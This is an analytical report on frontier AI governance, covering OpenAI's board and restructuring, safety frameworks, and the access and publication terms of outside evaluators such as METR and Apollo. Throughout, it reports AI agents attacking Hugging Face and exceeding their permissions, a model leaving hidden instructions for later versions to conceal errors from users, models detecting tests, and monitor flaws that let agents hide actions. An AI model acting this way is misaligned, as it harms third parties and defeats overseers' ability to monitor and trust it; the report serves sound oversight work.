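On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

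Helen Toner discussed the launch of ChatGPT in a 2024 podcast interview, and also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey described two examples in 2025. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and directors learned of the test from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

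OpenAI disputes that safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Even by OpenAI's account, the board could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive. It had the legal power to dismiss him, but staff and an investor could take most of the company elsewhere. Directors also had no other penalty suited to a skipped safety approval. A power to hold back one model is easier to use because it does not threaten everyone's job.

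#### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed this in return for 20 concessions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

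On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not investors' returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Kolter's committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards or stop a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, publish a yearly report on its mission and, within a year, have a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

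Not For Private Gain checked all 20 concessions in September 2026. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, the latter mainly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Three were possibly breached: the rule about considering only the mission, the promise of resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The critique's signatories are not neutral, since they had regarded the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they give OpenAI credit where they find evidence.

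Their best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and all except Kolter also sit on the company's board. The critique found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

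In November Bonta sued the company and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the case may not settle whether OpenAI has kept the restructuring conditions.

#### OpenAI's rule to halt at the Critical threshold

The *Preparedness Framework*'s one firm requirement for Critical hacking ability is that OpenAI halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level. It paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

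The run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not added the missing standards to the framework. OpenAI can reasonably say that it paused and added protections. But the managers who wanted to continue were choosing the standard that would let them do so, which a rule written in advance is meant to prevent.

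#### Anthropic's dropped promise

In the third version of its policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause or delay. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and in April it added a sentence to the policy confirming this.

On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not show that Anthropic was avoiding a pause, because the company had already published the kind of report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required.

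Supporters of the change can point out that risk reports give the public more information than the old thresholds did. GovAI notes that Anthropic can now use the reports to warn that the industry as a whole is taking unacceptable risks, even while the company itself carries on. This information is useful, but publishing it does not stop a test or a release.

Calvin also complained about the dropped promise and Anthropic's heavy spending on computing power to speed up its own AI research. According to thezvi, Amodei replied by pointing to costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as very strict filtering of biological content. Those steps suggest that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they do not oblige it to stop.

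The old promise was weaker than it looked in any case, because Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and so remove the obligation when it became inconvenient. For anyone relying on a safety framework, the rules for amending it matter as much as the thresholds.

### The case for letting the company decide

Developers have three good arguments for keeping these decisions in-house. They know their models best, and outsiders who lack internal data can be badly wrong, as METR was about the pace of Anthropic's research. Developers can also act within seconds, while an outside body might need days to understand the problem. And if one company holds back alone, it may only let a less careful competitor take the lead.

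OpenAI adds that releasing AI can make people safer. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argue that society adapts better when many people can use AI. They compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads and seat belts while people kept driving (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

The Hugging Face attack undermines the argument from knowledge. OpenAI had all the records, but they did not help while nobody was examining them. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

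OpenAI has not always acted quickly. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, a monitor caught it and the company halted training of its most powerful models until 1 October. In June and July, staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue. The need for speed is a good reason to let many people inside a company stop a test, but not to let one person start or resume a dangerous one, because that decision can usually wait for a second person's approval.

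The argument about rivals is harder to test, since no leading developer has stopped for long. Short delays have not forced Anthropic or OpenAI out of the competition. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for months, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). A pause of a year or more might still have the effect that Anthropic fears, and would probably need rivals to pause too.

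### Signs of a real veto

A body is more likely to refuse a release if the people who want the release cannot choose or dismiss the body's members. Anthropic's trustees largely meet this condition. Kolter does too, but his colleagues on the committee also owe duties to the company whose releases they review.

The body also needs information that management has not selected. It should have its own staff and be able to question engineers privately and see the original test records. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended for information on what Altman told them and on chance encounters. The trust's new right to request an outside review would help Anthropic's trustees avoid that dependence if they used it.

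Companies should record each decision in writing before the release, including the date, the model version, the evidence and any dissent. Because there were documents to ask for, Toner could discover that two GPT-4 features lacked approval. OpenAI promises to record its advisory group's decisions and reasoning and to give employees a summary on request, except for highly sensitive information.

Finally, there should be at least one known case in which the body refused and management complied. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will give up a release at an awkward moment, but not that anyone could have forced Altman to do so if he had disagreed. The two delays Kolter described are better evidence of such power, because a board committee requested them. OpenAI could make this evidence much more convincing by publishing which models were delayed, for how long and what the committee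 wanted fixed.

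## Setting the terms of an outside test

An outside evaluator can provide a board or the public with information that management has not selected. But the developer has to give the evaluator access, and the contract between them largely determines what the evaluator can discover.

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that each developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge that month. OpenAI's first four agreements, announced on 16 November, had much narrower terms. By early December one of the four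 evaluators was complaining publicly about its access.

### What the test covers

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses the calculations inside models. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which thezvi quoted at length, and from two of the evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

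| Evaluator | Subject | Team and duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Unclear | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
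| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The narrow scope has some merit, since METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and may learn more from studying it closely than from a hurried survey of everything. But its conclusions will apply only to that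 run.

A bigger gap, as thezvi pointed out, is that no agreement includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None of the four evaluators would have been assigned to ask why OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue in June and July 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's agreements focus on alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring. None is mainly about permissions, although agents that got past their restrictions caused the Hugging Face attack.

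Apollo's agreement is the most specific about what the outside test should establish. It lists four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims need different evidence. To check the one about internal use, for example, Apollo would need records of what models did when staff used them for everyday work.

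OpenAI and Apollo soon disagreed about how much of this evidence Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

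Both accounts could be true. Chen confirmed that the run was a reinforcement learning run, which, however large, is one part of one model's training. Records from it could show whether that run rewarded deception, but they would reveal little about other models or training stages. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. A contract can prevent this kind of dispute by listing, for each claim, the models, training stages and dates that the evaluator's access will cover.

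An evaluator can sometimes do useful work without running the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their comments led to changes in the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. Such a reviewer can judge whether the method was sound, but has to trust that the developer carried it out properly.

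### How deeply the evaluator can look

The table runs from the shallowest kind of access to the deepest. Evaluators often have several kinds at once.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product or interface | What an ordinary user can make the product do | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
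| The model's full written reasoning | Signs that the model is deceiving the tester or doing badly on purpose | Anything the model does not write down |
| Internal states, and the ability to fine-tune | Whether the model recognises a test; what further training could bring out | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Records of training and internal use | When bad behaviour began and how often it happens | Anything missing from the records supplied |
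| Employee-like access to systems, staff and documents | Whether safeguards and procedures work in practice | Problems that the evaluator has no time to look for |

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the version of a model that it plans to release and grants deeper access when a test requires it. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, all through an online interface. The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further by supplying their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

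Internal states are the numbers a model computes while it works on an input. Researchers can search them for signs that the model recognises a test, even if its written reasoning never mentions one. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show when a tester simply asks for them, so ARC's inability to fine-tune GPT-4 in 2022 weakened its conclusions.

Employee-like access lets evaluators study the company as well as the model. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found flaws, including a software setting that could be changed to make the system misclassify an internal agent's activity. This made the monitors much less likely to check that agent. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators could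 not have found it by questioning the model through a public interface.

#### How shallow tests reassure falsely

A good result on the finished model can be accurate and still mislead people about the danger. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do more embedded work, but the dates support it, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during internal testing.

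Behaviour during training may also leave no obvious trace in the finished model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator could look for such notes directly in the training records. Without those records, the evaluator would have to provoke the behaviour again in the finished model, which may behave better than usual if it detects a test.

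Rare events are hard to find in a small sample. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. An outsider who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Records flagged by the developer's monitors are quicker to review, but they leave out whatever the monitors missed. An evaluator therefore needs the flagged records, a random sample of the rest and, if possible, a way to search everything.

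Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would not mistake a light check for a thorough one. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. OpenAI's November agreements would probably rank near the bottom, since the known ones are short and rely heavily on material that OpenAI selects.

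### How long the evaluator has

Three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could not query the model involved, and they had so many records to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. With more time, the researchers could have checked more of that work themselves.

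By this measure the November agreements are an improvement. Apollo's four months are much longer than the 20 business days mentioned in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum operating conditions. Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 working days, minus the Christmas and New Year holidays. Transluce has also promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, which should make its pilot easier to compare with others.

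Another weakness of a fixed period is that the developer keeps changing its systems. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring at the time, so the findings describe the system only as it stood on or before the first day. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A contract could reserve a few days for a return visit.

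*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. Until developers and evaluators can do this, it suggests regular visits that the evaluator can extend if it finds something. It also considers unannounced visits. A developer that chooses the date can avoid an awkward week or tidy up beforehand, so an evaluator learns more about ordinary practice if it can choose some of the dates.

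### Who does the work, and whom they may question

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security problems, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones treats such approval as a sign that the assessments are not independent. But countries must also consent to each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could reject people because they are critical or especially skilled. A contract can reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for rejection and requiring the developer to give its reasons in writing.

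Limits on interviews are a more serious problem. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a warning cannot discuss it with Apollo in private. Developers worry that staff will reveal too much in casual conversation, but such conversations are also how an evaluator hears about problems that nobody has reported to management.

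Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

This restriction is one of the clearest differences between the agreements and Altman's pledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines employee-like access as roughly the access that the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have. Those employees can presumably message a colleague without asking a lawyer first. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

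### Why developers want limits

OpenAI gave two main reasons for its terms. It said embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, so it wanted to start with pilots and expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was already sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The plan for a longer Transluce assessment with broader access in early 2027 suggests that OpenAI may be sincere about deepening the relationships.

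An evaluator on site may learn secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing systems unrelated to the test, and could later take a job with a rival. Developers can keep evaluators away from unrelated work, log what they open and escort them around the building. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, and both researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Contracts can also impose a cooling-off period. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements also include cooling-off periods. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

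**Security.** A remote evaluator needs a password or access key, which thieves can steal, as they did from METR. An evaluator who works on the developer's premises and machines does not have to keep such credentials elsewhere. Security is therefore a good reason to restrict remote tests of the most sensitive systems, but a weaker reason to refuse evaluators on-site access to them.

Outside tests take up developers' staff time, because someone has to vet the evaluators, set up their equipment and answer their questions. Standard contracts and one employee to coordinate the visit would save some of this time. Evaluators are probably shorter of staff than developers, because few organisations can do the work. While someone from METR or Apollo is working inside one company, that person is unavailable to test another company's model before release.

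An AI evaluator's notes could become evidence against the developer in court. In a similar case, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one takes on a legal risk that its less careful rivals avoid. The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about any legal demand for its records and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that some risk will remain, because an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would be worthless.

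#### Protecting the evaluator's tests

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer stores the questions and later trains a model on them, the model may do well on the test without being any safer. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it does not store their prompts or the model's responses.

This protection is harder to arrange when evaluators work on the developer's own machines. The sample contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 also count the evaluator's "work product" as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator should make sure this phrase excludes tests it had already written, and should keep some tests away from the developer altogether. If a later model does much better on tests the developer has seen than on equally hard tests the developer hasn't seen, training on the questions is a likely explanation.

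### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators payment, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the money. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

Anthropic chose a different kind of partner, the consulting company Accenture. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, it announced that Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access comparable to an employee's and said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The promise was broader than OpenAI's agreements but harder to check because, by Anthropic's own account, many details were unsettled, including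 what information embedded evaluators should see and how they should report their findings.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported their minimum conditions:

- frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator
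- the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies
- it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It was already Anthropic's business partner, and it earns money helping companies and governments use AI. A report that made Anthropic's models look dangerous could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, although it says the money should come from a shared fund or from governments in the long term.

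Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It is much bigger than the specialist nonprofits, so it can supply more people and is less likely to need any single developer's fees. It also knows how businesses use AI. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and Accenture to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture's work would be most useful for questions with clear answers, such as whether a monitor covers every internal agent. Anthropic would do better to rely on an evaluator with less at stake when people disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

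METR, which takes no money from AI companies or their executives, comes closer to the letter's conditions. In September it was negotiating to join Anthropic's programme at its own expense. Even so, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing fees also removes only part of METR's dependence on developers, because it still uses their models for free. With enough donations it could pay for the public models, but only the company that made an unreleased model can provide access to it.

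Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI still has a reason to please it. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give that work less weight as a check on OpenAI.

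### When the developer refuses access

Evaluators can seldom know at the start everything they will need. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, for example, researchers found gaps in the transcripts they had received and asked for a fuller set. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers grant such requests unless they have a specific reason not to and, if they refuse, explain why to the evaluator.

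OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. These exceptions are broad, and Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a claim of technical difficulty is true. Apollo can at least explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

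Transluce's terms are more detailed. Its staff can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how these decisions affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if that fails. This gives the committee a source of information outside management. But its part-time members may struggle to settle a technical argument in the middle of a six-week test. A contract could set a deadline of a few days for each decision and extend the test by the time the evaluator spent waiting.

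The contract should also specify how a refusal to share information affects the result. If a developer withholds its records of internal use, the evaluator should list the claim that no model misbehaved during that use as unproved, rather than omit it. Otherwise a developer can get a better report by refusing the most awkward requests.

Some developers may want an exit clause, which would let them withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions such a clause as a way to make developers more willing to take part. The clause would also let them abandon any test that was going badly. An evaluator that accepts it should keep the right to announce that the test took place and that the developer ended it early.

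## Deciding what outside testers may publish

Developers usually give evaluators deep access only if the evaluators accept limits on what they publish. The hardest cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and important evidence of danger. Under the terms that evaluators have disclosed, the developer nearly always decides whether the public may see such facts. The terms differ more in what the evaluator may say about that decision.

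### From full approval to full control

Under the strictest rule, an evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish anything. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it applied this rule to results from red teaming before a release. Evaluators who tested a released model on their own had the least access, but they could publish without asking. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report went into a system card.

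An approval rule can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose four out of ten evaluations find a serious problem, and the developer approves all six favourable reports but only one of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reports, 86% of them favourable, although only 60% of the evaluations were. Readers who know about the rule can't tell how much to discount the good news, because nobody publishes the number of blocked reports.

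A redaction right is narrower because it lets the developer remove information from an evaluator's report, usually facts that are not public, but leaves the evaluator in control of the conclusions.

Even an evaluator with full editorial control will hold some things back. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding dangerous test data, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep developers from training on the full test. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which may need a full description of a flaw to fix it.

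| Rule | What a favourable report tells the reader | What the reader can't know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must approve the report | The evaluator reached this result, and the developer allowed its publication | How many unfavourable reports the developer blocked |
| The developer can remove facts, and the evaluator may not mention it | The evaluator stands by the conclusion | Whether important evidence is missing |
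| The developer can remove facts, and the evaluator may say so | The evaluator stands by the conclusion and has probably warned of any large gap in the evidence | What another expert would make of the missing evidence |
| The evaluator controls the whole text | The evaluator chose both the conclusion and the evidence | Whether the evaluator toned the report down |

Evaluators may tone down a report under any of these rules, because the developer controls their access to its next model.

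### The redaction summary statement

METR now begins some of its reports with a redaction summary statement. In the standard version, METR states that the developer removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR can qualify the statement if that is not true.

In an earlier, less formal example, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what METR had left out of its published 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The omissions were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

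If an evaluator is free to announce every important redaction, readers can take the lack of an announcement as evidence that nothing important was redacted. If the contract forbids such announcements, readers may be unable to tell a complete report from one missing its best evidence. The right to announce redactions also gives developers a reason to redact less, since an announced redaction invites questions.

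However, the evaluator alone judges what is important, and only in relation to its own conclusions. A figure that made no difference to METR's conclusions could matter a great deal to a regulator asking a different question.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and later that month OpenAI let outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

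#### Scope and data

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the team had seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour. Nearly all the transcripts the team saw dated from 7 July or later. Only one was from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the server the agents had used to communicate. For the rest of that earlier period, the team relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

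The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The team therefore could not say whether OpenAI had responded well.

The visit that OpenAI originally planned lasted two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The team then wrote a private report with questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI invited the researchers back for 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second private report, they noted that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit, on 15 and 16 August. METR published the public report ten days later.

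On the third visit, the researchers also learned that a word in the agents' messages was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as they had thought. If they had published after the second visit, their report would probably have included this mistake. By writing down what they could not establish, they may also have given OpenAI a reason to supply more data, since those gaps might otherwise have appeared in the public report.

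#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR said in its summary statement that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

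The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. It used angle brackets within them to mark any part whose meaning it was unsure of. Readers can tell which words are the agents' own, but they can't check METR's reading of a paraphrased passage. OpenAI also removed some figures about the scale of the experiments.

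#### Money and goodwill

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, which did much of the analysis. The credits covered a working expense, but they gave OpenAI some influence over the depth of the investigation, because a smaller allowance would have limited how much the team could analyse.

The authors disclosed a more worrying influence in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

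They still stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked, and thought the investigation set a strong precedent.

Critics replied that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the researchers again. Some also thought the team was too small and the date range too narrow. One wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Speaking more generally, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

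The critics are right about the terms, but the report is still useful. The authors were under pressure to be kind to OpenAI but had less reason to misdescribe the agents, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did during those days and weak evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. Its lack of criticism of the company doesn't mean the authors approved of that conduct.

### Three other arrangements

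#### Four companies and a silent exit

In a pilot assessment in early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. It wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the confidential facts METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit some reports for approval.

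But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were bad. METR said it offered this option partly to maintain good relationships.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report is therefore somewhat informative about the four companies as a group, but it is not a sound basis for deciding which is safest.

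#### A long private report and a short public one

After METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August, they gave the company a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they had done so in some previous evaluations. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future, according to CNA. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency.

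OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, because a detailed list of flaws could help someone evade the monitors. But this doesn't justify preventing the evaluators from saying whether OpenAI had redacted anything, since that information would seldom help an attacker. OpenAI did allow the summary to disclose one serious flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, but readers can't tell whether the private report contained worse ones.

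#### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR had more freedom to discuss redactions in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the best evidence.

METR's redaction statement appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said this table and other notes covered every redaction that mattered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR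 concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Some of METR's conclusions are easier to check than others. Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed agrees with the figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) calculated from Anthropic's own benchmark index. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic supplied the data for all of these figures, so they are not independent, but readers can at least compare them.

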